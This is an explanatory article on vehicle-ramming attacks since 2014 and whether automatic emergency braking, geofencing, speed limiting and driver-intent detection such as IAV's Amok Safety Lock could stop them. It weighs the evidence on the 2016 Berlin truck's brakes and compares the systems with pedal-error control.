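# Geofencing, speed limiting and automatic braking as defences against vehicle attacks

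## What would it mean for a vehicle to refuse to hit people?

A vehicle-ramming attack is the deliberate driving of a vehicle into people. Nothing in an ordinary car or truck prevents one, because the accelerator works the same way in front of a crowd as on an empty road. Since 2016, when truck attacks in Nice and Berlin killed 98 people, governments and engineers have asked whether vehicles could be designed to prevent such attacks. Many newer vehicles can already detect pedestrians, locate themselves on a map and apply their own brakes. In principle, a manufacturer could use those abilities to build a vehicle that will not run people down even when its driver wants it to. It is much less clear whether such a vehicle would work and what burdens it would place on the many drivers who have no intention of hitting anyone.

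The discussion centres on automatic emergency braking, geofencing and intelligent speed assistance. These are used mainly for road safety and traffic management, and defence against attackers is a later and more doubtful use.

### The attack record

Between January 2014 and March 2025, terrorists carried out 18 vehicle-ramming attacks in the West (North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand), killing 152 people. Jihadists carried out 15 of the attacks and right-wing extremists carried out three. Twelve of the attacks killed someone, and only one injured nobody. The number of attacks peaked in 2017, the year after the Nice and Berlin attacks, then fell until early 2025.

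The attackers used cars (including pickups) 13 times, trucks three times and vans twice. They owned nine of the vehicles, had rented seven and had stolen two. The three truck attacks caused 103 of the 152 deaths, 86 of them in Nice. Without Nice, trucks account for 17 of the remaining 66 deaths, so any estimate of the benefit of safer trucks depends heavily on whether one expects another attack on that scale.

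Six attacks matter most for what follows. Five of them are among the 18; Magdeburg is not.

| Attack | Vehicle | How obtained | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, 14 July 2016 | 19-tonne truck | Rented | 86 | 458 |
| Berlin, 19 December 2016 | Articulated truck | Stolen | 12 | 56 |
| Stockholm, 7 April 2017 | Truck | Stolen | 5 | 15 |
| Magdeburg, 20 December 2024 | BMW X3 | Rented | 6 | About 300 |
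| New Orleans, 1 January 2025 | Ford F-150 Lightning pickup | Rented | 14 | 57 |
| Munich, 13 February 2025 | Mini Cooper | Owned | 2 | 37 |

In Nice, the attacker drove through a Bastille Day crowd for more than a kilometre in just over four minutes before police shot him. The Berlin attacker shot a truck's regular driver, then drove the truck into a Christmas market. Twelve people died, including the regular driver, and a thirteenth victim died in 2021. The Stockholm attack, on a shopping street, led the Swedish authorities to look at geofencing. In New Orleans, the attacker drove about 400 metres along Bourbon Street, crashed, and opened fire before police killed him. The Munich attacker drove into a trade union demonstration, killing a two-year-old girl and her mother. A court gave him a life sentence in August 2026 for two murders and 23 attempted murders, according to The Straits Times'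 *Afghan jailed for life for deadly Munich car-ramming* (2026).

Whether the Magdeburg attack counts as terrorism depends on the definition. The driver killed six people at a Christmas market in just over a minute, at speeds of up to 48 km/h (ABC News, *Driver in 2024 Magdeburg Christmas market attack convicted of murder*, 2026). Investigators concluded that he had apparently acted out of anger over a legal dispute and some failed criminal complaints. His motive did not change the harm to the people in the market, and it would not change how a braking system responded.

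The count of 18 leaves out other attacks without a clear ideological motive, such as the one that killed six people at a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, in 2021. It also leaves out Israel and the Palestinian Territories, where ramming has a longer history. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) includes all of these. It uses a database at the Mineta Transportation Institute in California, which lists 324 attacks going back to 1964. Since 2012 there have been 85 attacks in the United States, 70 in Israel and the Palestinian Territories and 20 in China, though China has the most deaths, at 163. Between November 2024 and July 2025, 27 attacks killed 76 people, and only eight of the attacks were ideological. More than half of those deaths came from one attack in Guangdong, China, by a man upset about his divorce settlement.

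TRENDS's *Hostile Vehicle Attacks*, an analysis from a research institute, uses an even broader definition that includes attempts to intimidate or injure even one person with a vehicle. It covers nearly 800 incidents worldwide since January 2021, most of them everyday crime such as domestic violence. Depending on the definition, then, the problem is 18 attacks in eleven years or several hundred in a few years, and the two versions may call for different remedies. A terrorist plans an attack, but a driver who loses his temper uses the vehicle he is already sitting in, so equipment fitted to all vehicles as standard has some chance of being in that vehicle.

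Events since March 2025 fit the broader picture better than the narrow one. In April 2025 a man with a history of mental illness drove into a Filipino street festival in Vancouver, killing 11 people. In May a driver enraged by a crowd in his way injured well over a hundred football supporters in Liverpool. In July a man whom staff had reportedly removed from a nearby venue drove into people outside a Hollywood nightclub, injuring at least 37. In October an attacker in Manchester used a car and then a knife at a synagogue, and two people died. In May 2026 a driver hit pedestrians in a city-centre street in Leipzig, killing two.

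On 25 July 2026 a man drove a minivan into the crowd at Berlin Pride, killing one woman and injuring at least 29 people, and officials suspect an Islamist motive, according to Murphy's *Berlin Pride Attack Suspect Dies in Police Confrontation After Daylong Manhunt* (2026). A month later a driver in Caen, in northern France, rammed a group of people after an argument in a bar. The Associated Press' *Car rams pedestrians in northern France* (2026) gave an early toll of one dead, which later rose to two, and reported that officials were not treating the case as terrorism. In late October a car injured four or five people in Neustadt am Rübenberge, near Hanover. The suspects and the victims apparently knew each other, according to Xinhua's *Several injured as car driven into crowd in northern Germany* (2026). Of these eight cases, only Manchester and Berlin look like terrorism.

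### Barriers and rental checks

The law can punish vehicle attacks but has limited power to deter them. Of the 350 perpetrators in Jenkins and Butterworth's database, 96 died in their attacks. The researchers suspect that the risk of dying keeps the number of attacks down. Courts can do little to deter people who accept that risk, which is one reason most of the effort has gone into physical prevention.

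The usual defence against vehicle attacks is a barrier. Bollards, the posts that close a street to vehicles, spread in the United States after the Oklahoma City truck bombing of 1995, and about 90,000 American sites have added concrete ones since. They were first used to keep bombs away from buildings. After the attacks in Nice and Berlin, cities turned to stronger bollards and movable barriers to protect crowds. The great advantage of a barrier over anything inside a vehicle is that it works on every vehicle, however old, and requires no judgement about the driver. But it protects only the place where it stands. Berlin's police had put extensive barriers around the Pride event grounds in 2026, as Murphy notes, and the van struck people in a side street next to the park. Barriers also have to leave a way through for ambulances and fire engines, and in Magdeburg the driver entered the market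 by an emergency route.

Rental checks, the other main alternative, are meant to stop an attacker from getting a vehicle. They are relevant to only seven of the 18 terrorist attacks, but those seven, which include Nice, Barcelona, New York and New Orleans, account for 127 of the 152 deaths. A check works only if there is something suspicious to find, and preparation for a ramming seldom involves a crime. In Magdeburg, New Orleans and Munich, the police learned what the driver intended only seconds before he reached the crowd.

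Jenkins and Butterworth compare ramming with the 303 airline hijackings they count from 1968 to 1972. Hijackings fell steeply after the United States began screening every passenger in January 1973. They attribute the fall to both better security and the growing danger to hijackers. Drivers don't pass through a boarding gate where they could be screened, so a checkpoint that covered everywhere a vehicle could attack would have to be part of the vehicle.

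### The three technologies

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision with an obstacle in the vehicle's path, usually with cameras or radar, and brakes if the driver does not. The term in regulations is AEBS, for "advanced emergency braking system". Newer versions recognise pedestrians and cyclists as well as other vehicles.

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that triggers a rule in a vehicle, such as a speed cap or a stop. The vehicle compares its position with the map and applies the rule once it crosses the boundary. It doesn't need to detect people, so a truck entering a geofenced pedestrian street would slow down whether the street was full or empty.

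Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) determines the local speed limit from maps or cameras that read road signs, then warns drivers who exceed it or limits the vehicle's speed. If a driver heads towards a crowd without exceeding the limit, ISA does not intervene.

These systems detect an imminent collision, a position on a map or a speed, which are only rough proxies for what the driver intends. Even investigators with video and plenty of time have difficulty judging intent. Jenkins and Butterworth examined 52 incidents in which vehicles met crowds at American protests in 2020. Nine were clearly accidental and 19 clearly malicious, but another 16 were only "possibly" malicious. Some drivers panicked when they found themselves in the middle of an angry crowd. A vehicle would have to sort such cases in a second or less, without knowing what came before.

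### Warning, overridable, non-overridable

Since the vehicle cannot establish intention, a great deal depends on who has the last word. An override is a driver's action that cancels or overrules an intervention by the vehicle. Systems can then be placed on a scale according to how much authority they leave with the driver:

1. A warning. The vehicle alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration, and leaves the speed to him.
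2. An overridable intervention. The vehicle brakes or limits its speed, but the driver can overrule it.
3. A non-overridable intervention. The vehicle brakes or limits its speed, and continues to do so whatever the driver does.

The scale describes how far the driver can override a system, not how forcefully the system acts. A gentle speed cap is non-overridable if the driver cannot cancel it, even though full emergency braking may be overridable. The same technology can sit at different points on the scale. ISA, for example, could sound a chime, limit the speed until the driver overrides it, or limit the speed with no override.

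Harm refusal is a product's built-in refusal to carry out a user's command when it would injure someone. A vehicle "refuses" only figuratively, by applying a rule its manufacturer set in advance. Strictly speaking, only an intervention that the driver cannot override counts as harm refusal. A warning doesn't tell an attacker anything new, because he already knows that there are people in front of him. An overridable intervention is based on the assumption that a driver who insists has a good reason, perhaps because the sensors have mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. That is a sensible assumption about nearly everyone, but it allows an attacker who insists to carry out the attack after a delay.

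Some interventions that a driver cannot override also fall short of refusing harm. With a fixed top speed, for example, a driver can still steer a truck into a crowd. To refuse to hit people, the vehicle would have to detect that they are in danger and then stay stopped, or stay out of the area, even if the driver kept trying to drive on.

The weaker levels may still help against attacks. An override requires the driver to do something, and a person in the middle of a violent act may fail to do it. Even brief braking takes off some speed and gives people a little longer to get clear. A large share of attackers have planned nothing, and a loud warning or a sudden loss of speed might interrupt a burst of rage of the kind seen in Liverpool, though this is conjecture. It is much harder to imagine this working on someone who has prepared for weeks. But the attacker in Berlin in 2016 had hijacked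 a truck and killed its driver, and the truck's automatic brakes apparently brought it to a halt.

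## Can automatic emergency braking stop a deliberate attack?

The claim that automatic brakes stopped the Berlin truck comes from press reports published nine days after the attack, and little public evidence supports it. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of what automatic emergency braking does in ordinary traffic, which manufacturers designed it for.

### From sensor to brake

An AEB system uses forward-facing sensors. According to the German parliament's petitions committee (Petitionsausschuss des Bundestages), manufacturers mostly use radar, ultrasound or cameras, and a controller in the vehicle's electronics calculates whether a collision is coming and triggers the brakes. Radar is good at measuring distance and closing speed, while cameras are better at classifying the object. Classification matters because a parked car will stay still, but a pedestrian may stop or turn back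 within a single step.

From the distance and the closing speed, the controller estimates the time to collision, meaning the number of seconds until impact if nothing changes. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the standard for AEB in cars and vans, defines it as the distance to the target divided by the relative speed. Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead:

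time to collision = 20 m ÷ 13.9 m/s ≈ 1.4 s

The regulation requires the system to command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². At that rate the car needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5), or about 19.3 metres, to stop. If it brakes at once, it stops with less than a metre to spare, but if it starts half a second later, only 13 metres remain and it hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. These figures exclude the time the brakes take to build up pressure, but a good car on a dry road can brake nearly twice as hard.

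Most collisions that look likely two seconds ahead never happen, because the driver slows down or the pedestrian steps back. Engineers therefore tend to delay hard braking until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle, even though braking half a second earlier makes so much difference. A truck cannot swerve at the last moment as a car can, so its system can brake earlier. In tests reported by ADAC (2021), the German motoring club, two of three trucks avoided a stationary vehicle from speeds of up to 80 km/h.

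The regulation requires the system to warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking when the obstacle is another car and the system can predict the collision early enough. For a pedestrian, the warning may come as late as the start of braking.

### Required performance

Regulation 152 requires AEB for pedestrians to be active at least between 20 and 60 km/h. The scenario is a pedestrian crossing the road at 5 km/h. The original version, which entered into force in January 2020, sets the highest speed at which a passenger car may still hit the target:

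| Car's speed before braking | Highest permitted impact with a crossing pedestrian | Highest permitted impact with a stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0 | 0 |
| 40 km/h | 25 km/h | 0 |
| 50 km/h | 35 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 45 km/h | 35 km/h |

A car that approaches at 50 km/h can therefore hit a pedestrian at 35 km/h and still meet the standard. At the minimum deceleration, such a car starts braking less than ten metres, or about 0.8 seconds, before impact. It loses about half its kinetic energy in that distance, which could save the pedestrian's life. For some vans, the permitted impact speed is up to 15 km/h higher.

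These limits apply on dry roads and in light of at least 2,000 lux, roughly as bright as an overcast day. The regulation allows performance to fall in other conditions, but the system may not switch itself off or drastically change its strategy. This is a serious limitation against vehicle attacks, because those in Nice, Berlin, Magdeburg and New Orleans all took place after dark. Regulators were still seeking to improve night performance in September 2025, when Germany proposed that a UN working party take up AEB for pedestrians at night, according to UNECE's *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025).

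Trucks come under a separate standard, UN Regulation 131, which mainly addresses rear-end collisions, such as a truck running into the back of a traffic jam. *Notbrems-Assistenzsysteme für Nutzkraftwagen*, a leaflet from the Landesverkehrswacht, a German road safety association, explains that the system should help the driver recognise such a situation, warn him urgently and then intervene if he fails to brake or steer away. ADAC notes that manufacturers have also developed pedestrian detection with automatic braking for trucks, but at the September 2025 meeting the Canadian and Danish representatives were still discussing how mature such systems were. Good results against stationary vehicles are therefore weak evidence of how a truck would respond to a crowd. This matters because trucks account for about two thirds of the deaths in the terrorist attacks counted above.

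### The driver's authority

United Nations Regulation 152 also lets the driver override AEB. The driver can take control during any intervention "through a conscious action", which can be any positive action indicating awareness of the emergency. The manufacturer must give the testers a list of these actions.

This rule is based on a road-traffic treaty, but it also has a practical purpose. *Trucks as weapons* (2016), an explainer by the German broadcaster DW, gives the example of a car parked beside a narrow, winding road. The truck's sensors may indicate that the road is blocked when the driver can see room to pass. Insurance Journal's *Deploying Technology, Security Measures to Fight Weaponization of Autos* (2017) reports that most systems with this limitation, including those of the parts supplier Continental, let the driver overrule the computer, largely because a few cameras or radar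 sensors may pick up false signals.

The driver's ability to override AEB is a much bigger obstacle to stopping attacks than the physics of braking. AEB compensates for drivers who are distracted, asleep or slow to react, but an attacker is attentive and uses the controls deliberately. The system therefore receives much the same inputs from an attacker as from a careful driver overriding a false alarm. Speed would not necessarily have prevented AEB from working in Berlin and Magdeburg, where the attackers drove at just under 50 km/h, well within the range in which Regulation 152 requires a car's system to be active.

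Even if AEB reduced the speed of the first impact, it is hard to predict how it would then respond to people falling, running and crossing the vehicle's path from all sides, because the standard is built around one pedestrian crossing a road.

### What stopped the truck in Berlin?

If the press reports are right, automatic braking worked better in the Berlin truck than this reasoning would suggest. DW's *Automatic brakes stopped Berlin truck* (2016) summarises a joint investigation that the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcasters NDR and WDR published on 28 December 2016. They reported that the truck, a Scania R 450, stopped after 70 to 80 metres because its automatic braking system engaged after sensing a collision.

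IBTimes UK's *Automatic braking system may have saved lives during Berlin Christmas market attack* attributes this explanation to investigators. It also quotes an unnamed government spokesperson, who told Süddeutsche Zeitung, "This technology has saved lives." Neither article names an investigator or describes a technical finding, such as a brake command stored in the truck's electronics.

Reuters' *Automatic brakes installed in truck used in Berlin attack prevented more deaths* (2016) was more cautious, reporting that it was unclear whether the truck had AEB at all. The only material it cited from Scania, the truck's maker, was a 2013 video about the introduction of an improved system, which does not confirm that the system worked in this case. The truck's registration date would be needed to tell whether EU law required it to have AEB. The EU was still phasing in the requirement, which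 would cover all newly registered trucks above 3.5 tonnes only from November 2018, according to *Vermeidung von LKW-Auffahrunfällen auf Bundesautobahnen durch Notbremssysteme* (2016), a briefing by the German parliament's research service.

The official technical report came too late to be the basis of the press story. In July 2017 the federal prosecutor Thomas Beck told a committee of Berlin's state parliament that the forensic examination of the truck was complete but the written report had not arrived. The expert had told him that it was laborious to reconstruct the truck's many electronic systems without destroying their data. Beck said that the truck had entered the market at about 49 km/h and stopped after 60 to 80 metres. He did not mention automatic brakes, according to the transcript of the hearing (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2017).

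Beck's evidence is also relevant to an earlier theory that the truck's regular driver had fought the attacker and forced the truck to stop. The autopsy could not establish whether the driver could still act after being shot, but his body had no injuries suggesting a struggle.

The truck's tachograph, which records speed, provides more precise figures. Three opposition parties published them in a dissent from the Bundestag's inquiry into the attack, the *Vorläufiges Sondervotum der Fraktionen FDP, DIE LINKE und Bündnis 90/Die Grünen* (2021). The truck last accelerated at 19:59:47, to about 49 km/h. It began to slow two seconds later, which a crash expert considered the possible moment of impact, and stopped at 20:00:05.

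If those times and the distance of 60 to 80 metres are right, the truck took about 16 seconds to stop. Emergency braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in under three seconds and about 19 metres. With steady braking over 16 seconds, it would have travelled about 109 metres, well beyond where it stopped, so it must have lost much of its speed early and then rolled on slowly. Collisions with market stalls, light or intermittent braking, or the driver taking his foot off the accelerator could have caused this, but full automatic braking from the first impact until the truck stopped could not. The data are consistent with an automatic brake that acted partially or only for a time, but they don't show that there was one, and the dissent's account of the drive does not mention one.

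The Bundestag inquiry dealt mostly with matters other than braking. Its 1,873-page final report examines possible failures by the security authorities before and after the attack, according to HWR Berlin's *Untersuchungsausschuss zum Breitscheidplatz-Attentat* (2021), a notice from the university where two of the inquiry's experts taught. *Summarische Betrachtung aus kriminalistischer und kriminaltechnischer Perspektive zum Anschlag auf dem Breitscheidplatz* (2021), by one of those experts, Christian Matzdorf, lists the questions that members put to the experts. Those about the truck concern fingerprints, DNA and whether someone else could have been driving, and none are about what the brakes did.

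Among politicians, Volker Ullrich, a conservative member of the Bundestag, endorses the braking explanation most clearly. In an essay on the inquiry's results, *Der Anschlag am Berliner Breitscheidplatz* (2021), he writes that an automatic emergency braking system stopped the truck and also steered it out of the market. He cites no evidence for either claim, and the second makes the first less convincing, because emergency braking systems do not steer. The sources make automatic braking a plausible explanation for part of what happened, but they do not establish it as fact.

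### Braking after an impact

The press account is also odd because AEB is supposed to act before a collision, yet the Berlin system supposedly engaged after one. According to DW, a driver can normally override the system, but once the sensors register a collision, the brakes activate regardless of what the driver does. The article says this "apparently" happened in Berlin and gives no technical source for it.

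It could have happened in at least two ways, both conjectural. The truck's forward sensors might have registered a market stall or another large object as a stationary vehicle, the kind of obstacle truck AEB is built for. In that case, the brakes would have responded to the next collision, after the truck had already hit people. Alternatively, the truck might have had a separate function that brakes after an impact to prevent a second crash. Some vehicles have this function, but it does not meet the regulatory definition of AEB. Either mechanism could have protected people further along the truck's path, but not those it hit first.

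The comparison with Nice made the press story more persuasive than it should have been. IBTimes UK suggested that without automatic brakes, the devastation in Berlin might have been on a par with Nice. The Nice truck, a Renault Midlum, may well have lacked AEB, because Renault introduced the model long before the EU required the system. But the attacks differed in many other ways. The Nice attacker drove along a seafront promenade, whereas the Berlin attacker drove a truck loaded with about 25 tonnes of steel down an aisle between market stalls and came out on a road beside the market. The layout of the market and the collisions along the way could account for much of the difference in how far the trucks travelled. Two attacks are too few to separate the effect of these factors from that of the brakes.

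### Newer vehicles

The attacks in Magdeburg, New Orleans and Munich should be more informative because the attackers used cars and a pickup, and pedestrian detection is more developed for these than for trucks. The New Orleans vehicle, a Ford F-150 Lightning, probably had AEB. Ford began selling the model in 2022, and Insurance Journal reported that twenty manufacturers had promised to put AEB in almost all their new American vehicles by that year. We can't tell from the model names alone what equipment the BMW X3 in Magdeburg and the Mini Cooper in Munich had.

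The vehicles in these attacks hit people, but that alone does not show that AEB failed. A vehicle may have had no AEB, or its sensors may have failed to detect people in a dense crowd. The system may also have braked and then released the brakes when the driver overrode it, in which case it worked as the regulation intends. Better sensors would help with missed detections but not with an override. Only the data stored in the vehicles could show which explanation applies.

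## Could a vehicle recognise an attack and brake against the driver's will?

An attentive driver can override AEB, so a defence against attackers would have to remove that power, at least for the few seconds when it matters. In *On-Board Computers and Sensors Could Stop Next Car-Based Attack* (2017), the computer scientist Jeremy Straub suggested programming cars to override the driver when people are in the way.

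Straub also saw that a driver could accelerate at a crowd too fast for the brakes to stop the car in time, so he suggested limiting a car's speed near pedestrians to one from which it could stop before reaching them. If a car can brake at 9 m/s² and the nearest person is d metres away, its highest safe speed is √(2 × 9 × d) metres per second. That is only 34 km/h at five metres and 22 km/h at two. If the system had to allow for a sudden swerve onto the pavement, traffic on many city streets would have to move very slowly.

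He raised several objections to his own idea. The system might mistake marchers in a parade for people in danger, or trap a driver whose car was surrounded by attackers. Police and ambulance crews often need to drive close to crowds. Insurance Journal reported that the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, which represented companies including General Motors, Ford and Toyota, said it would consider anti-terrorist measures but wanted to rule out "unintended trade-offs to road safety".

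### The Amok Safety Lock

IAV, a German engineering firm, built a prototype that Graciano, Kvesic and colleagues, in *Amok Safety Lock (ASL)*, described in 2019. The name comes from the German *Amokfahrt*, a rampage in a vehicle. The engineers set four requirements:

1. Estimate the driver's intention.
2. Predict collisions with pedestrians.
3. Look for manoeuvres that would avoid those collisions.
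4. If the intention appears "nefarious" and no such manoeuvre remains, stop the vehicle and warn people nearby, with no possibility of an override.

The function measures the positions of the accelerator, brake pedal and steering wheel, so "nefarious" is a strong word for what it detects. Drivers who find themselves heading for a pedestrian normally brake or steer away, and the function classifies a driver who does neither as nefarious. If the driver tries to avoid the collision, the function leaves him in control, even when it calculates that he will not succeed.

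Two further conditions reduce the risk of braking without good cause. The vehicle must be travelling between 10 and 80 km/h, which excludes a car edging through a crowd that touches someone. It must also have left the road, which the function determines from kerbs, road markings and precise positioning.

To predict a collision, the function assumes that pedestrians keep moving at a constant speed. It models the vehicle's path with clothoids, curves that tighten steadily in the way a car's path does as the driver turns the wheel. From this it divides the surroundings into three regions:

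| Region | Ground it covers | What the function uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "most critical" | Ground the vehicle will cover whatever the driver does | Triggering the brakes |
| 2, "critical" | Ground the vehicle will cover if the driver changes nothing | Predicting collisions |
| 3, "latent critical" | Ground the vehicle could reach if the driver changed its motion | Selecting the pedestrians to consider |

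When someone is in region 2, the function searches for a way past. It takes the nearest person in the vehicle's path as a reference and sorts everyone in region 3 into groups. Pedestrians less than about a vehicle's width apart belong to the same group, because the vehicle could not pass between them. The function does nothing as long as it finds a path between the groups that also misses any other objects.

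The system triggers when the driver has neither braked nor steered away and the last chance to avoid a collision is about to pass, with a small margin for the system's reaction time. The vehicle then brakes to a standstill, whatever the driver does with the accelerator, while sounding the horn and switching on the front, rear and turn lights.

At higher speeds, braking only when no escape path remains can be too late to prevent a collision, because a car can swerve around someone later than it can stop for him. A car travelling at 80 km/h needs about 27 metres to stop at 9 m/s², but it can move 1.2 metres sideways at 7 m/s² in about 0.6 seconds, or 13 metres. If it were heading for a person standing alone with free space on both sides, and the brakes came on only when the swerve was no longer possible, it would hit him at roughly 58 km/h. A dense crowd leaves no gap to swerve into, so the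 function could brake earlier. Searching for a path therefore works better for crowds than for lone pedestrians, which suits a defence against vehicle-ramming attacks.

### Tests with virtual pedestrians

IAV tested the function in simulations and in a real vehicle, using a method it calls Vehicle-in-the-Loop. The pedestrians and roads in the vehicle tests existed only in software. Virtual sensors detected them and passed the data to the function, which ran on an ordinary laptop and controlled the real brakes. A display on the windscreen showed the tester the virtual people in the real surroundings. The engineers varied the speed, the driver's steering and braking, the pedestrians' movement, whether other people blocked the way round, and whether the vehicle was on or off the road.

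In one test, the driver kept accelerating towards a pedestrian. The function triggered the brakes and the vehicle stopped, although the driver never touched the brake pedal. The engine then stalled.

This is good evidence that a computer can take control of a vehicle's speed away from its driver. It is much weaker evidence that the function would work in a real crowd, where people hide one another from the cameras and some are falling or running. Graciano and colleagues acknowledge that they largely did not address faulty sensor data and that this must be done before deployment. In November 2025, the Bundestag's petitions committee concluded that current systems are unsuited to preventing deliberate collisions because they cannot reliably distinguish a person from an object. IAV's engineers also report no trials in ordinary traffic, which would be needed to find out how often the function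 brakes for no reason.

A production version would also need a rule for what happens after the stop. The test ended when the engine stalled, which cannot happen in an electric car. Under the petition before the Bundestag committee, vehicles would stay immobilised for 60 minutes after hitting people. That would keep an attacker from driving on, but it would also strand a driver who had hit someone by accident.

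### Attacks on and off the road

The speed range fits the known attacks fairly well, since the drivers in Berlin in 2016 and in Magdeburg reached just under 50 km/h. The off-road condition fits them less well. In IAV's reference scenario, a car leaves the road and heads for pedestrians. The Berlin attack was similar, because the truck turned off a road into a market. In Magdeburg, the driver went 400 metres through the market crowd, according to CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy at West Point. The function might have treated the aisles of that market as road, depending on its map and kerb detection.

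In New Orleans, the victims were on a street with kerbs and a carriageway. Marches and parades, such as those in Munich and Liverpool, also take place on roads. A vehicle that stays on the road never meets the condition. Graciano and colleagues report that about 86% of deaths in ramming attacks occurred in "public streets or public gatherings". That figure combines the two, so we can't tell from it how many people died on a carriageway, but the share is probably large.

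Without the condition, a function that assumes constant walking speed would sometimes predict a collision that was never going to happen, because drivers on ordinary roads routinely head towards people who are about to step out of the way. The vehicle needs information on whether a street is open to traffic at that moment. Kerbs and road markings don't show this, but an up-to-date digital map could.

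Where the conditions are met, the benefit could be large even if the function triggers late. The car might still hit the first people in its path, but at the speeds seen in Magdeburg it would stop within 20 metres instead of continuing for 400.

### Does a missing reaction show intent?

Drivers who are not attacking anyone may also fail to brake or steer away. A driver who has lost consciousness does neither, and one who panics may freeze. A driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake may press it harder as the car speeds up, which produces much the same signals as an attack. Such errors also happen outside car parks. When cars are already moving, pedal-error crashes happen across a wide range of speeds, from low to high, according to *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について*, a paper from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT).

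This confusion does little harm to the decision to brake. All of these drivers are about to hit someone and none has a reason to go on, so the vehicle should brake in every case. Graciano and colleagues describe the aim as preventing harm whether or not the driver intends it. The label "nefarious" becomes dangerous only if it leads to more than braking, such as an automatic report to the police about a man who has had a heart attack.

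The more serious mistakes involve drivers who have a good reason not to brake, such as someone escaping from attackers. In principle, a vehicle could also assess the people around it. A General Motors patent by Khamis, Tong and Burns (2025) describes an autonomous vehicle that estimates the risk of "adversarial behavior" from pedestrians. If that estimate were reliable, the vehicle could let a threatened driver escape. But bystanders who pound on a car to stop an attack behave much like people attacking its driver, so the vehicle could misjudge their intentions as well as the driver's.

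In China, Ji, Yuan and Cheng (2026), in *A Human Factors Engineering Approach to Feature Extraction and Safety Intervention*, tried to measure the driver's intention more directly. They used 26 court cases of deliberate collisions with pedestrians, combining surveillance video with data from event data recorders, which store a vehicle's speed, steering and braking around a crash. Their risk score is a weighted sum:

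R = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here sᵢ measures how abnormal a feature is and wᵢ is its weight. The vehicle's acceleration, steering and braking account for half the total weight. The driver's state, including gaze, grip on the wheel and facial expression, accounts for 30%, and the surroundings account for 20%. A low score triggers a warning, and a medium score triggers vibration and some resistance in the controls. If the score rises sharply to more than 6 out of 10 and stays there for over two seconds, the system limits the engine's torque and applies the brakes.

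Ji and colleagues report that the system identified deliberate collisions with 83.5% accuracy and interfered with normal driving 6.8% of the time. They attribute these figures to "practical road tests" but do not explain how road tests could include deliberate collisions. In their other results, only 17.2% of 26 deliberate collisions reached the level at which the system would brake, though this can't be a simple count, as 17.2% of 26 is about four and a half. In most of these collisions, the driver would have received a warning or felt some resistance in the controls. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds. Facial expression is also a poor guide to violence, because drivers are often angry but rarely run anyone over.

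A patent application from 2019, reproduced on USPTO.report, describes an autonomous vehicle that predicts when another object is about to hit a vulnerable person and moves to intercept the object. This approach doesn't depend on identifying the driver's intention and would work against a vehicle of any age, but only if a suitably equipped car were nearby.

### Pedal-error control

The closest system in production to the Amok Safety Lock corrects drivers who press the wrong pedal. Regulators call it acceleration control for pedal error (ACPE). Japan proposed an international standard because its older drivers are eight times more likely than younger drivers to make this mistake, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. The resulting standard, UN Regulation 175, came into force in June 2025. The United Nations (2024) lists 59 parties that apply it,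 including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

In the test, the car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. To pass, the car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would without the system, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*. Japan will require the system in new models of cars with automatic transmission from September 2028, and a year later for imports. South Korea plans to follow in 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*.

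The first version covered only vehicles and walls as obstacles. An amendment adds pedestrians, light trucks of up to 3.5 tonnes, and cars that are creeping, or rolling slowly as an automatic does when the driver releases the brake. Japan will apply these rules to new models from September 2030, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026). But a creeping car can pass without stopping if it suppresses the acceleration by the moment of impact, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要*.

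Drivers can override pedal-error control in two ways. The regulation allows the system to be switched off, provided that the car displays this to the driver and meets rules on when the function returns. Some systems also allow acceleration when they detect signs that the driver intends it. SoraNews24's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents* (2025) lists recent braking, an uphill slope and the use of a turn signal among these signs. IAV's Amok Safety Lock, by contrast, is meant to act when the driver appears to be doing something on purpose.

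BMW's version, called start monitoring, brakes as well as suppressing acceleration. The company announced it in August 2026 as standard equipment for its new generation of cars, the Neue Klasse, beginning with the iX3. It acts when an obstacle is less than a metre away, the car is moving at no more than 2 km/h and the driver presses the accelerator unusually fast and hard. The car then brakes to a stop, whether it was moving forwards or backwards, according to BMW Group's *With the launch of the Neue Klasse* (2026).

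Notebookcheck's *Here's how the BMW iX3 wants to prevent parking accidents* describes this as overriding the driver's input, which is accurate for that one press of the pedal. BMW's announcement does not say whether a driver who keeps trying can then drive on. It does say that drivers can at any time override a separate function that stops the car when a camera detects that they are no longer fit to drive.

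BMW also uses signs of the driver's intent in its other systems, mainly to avoid interfering with the driver. Its lane-keeping assistant treats a turn signal, a steering movement or a glance over the shoulder as evidence of a deliberate manoeuvre, and then intervenes only if it detects a foreseeable risk, according to BMW Group's *When do active safety intervene* (2026).

### Correcting an error and judging a motive

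Pedal-error control and the Amok Safety Lock respond to similar signals: an obstacle ahead and a driver who is not braking for it. Governments agreed on a standard for pedal errors only about two years after Japan's proposal, but IAV's engineers acknowledged that the Amok Safety Lock would conflict with existing vehicle regulations.

Much of the difference lies in what the driver wants. Someone who has hit the wrong pedal was trying to stop, so he will probably be grateful if the car stops for him. The Amok Safety Lock acts against the driver's will, and if it activates wrongly, it sounds the horn and treats an innocent person as a would-be killer.

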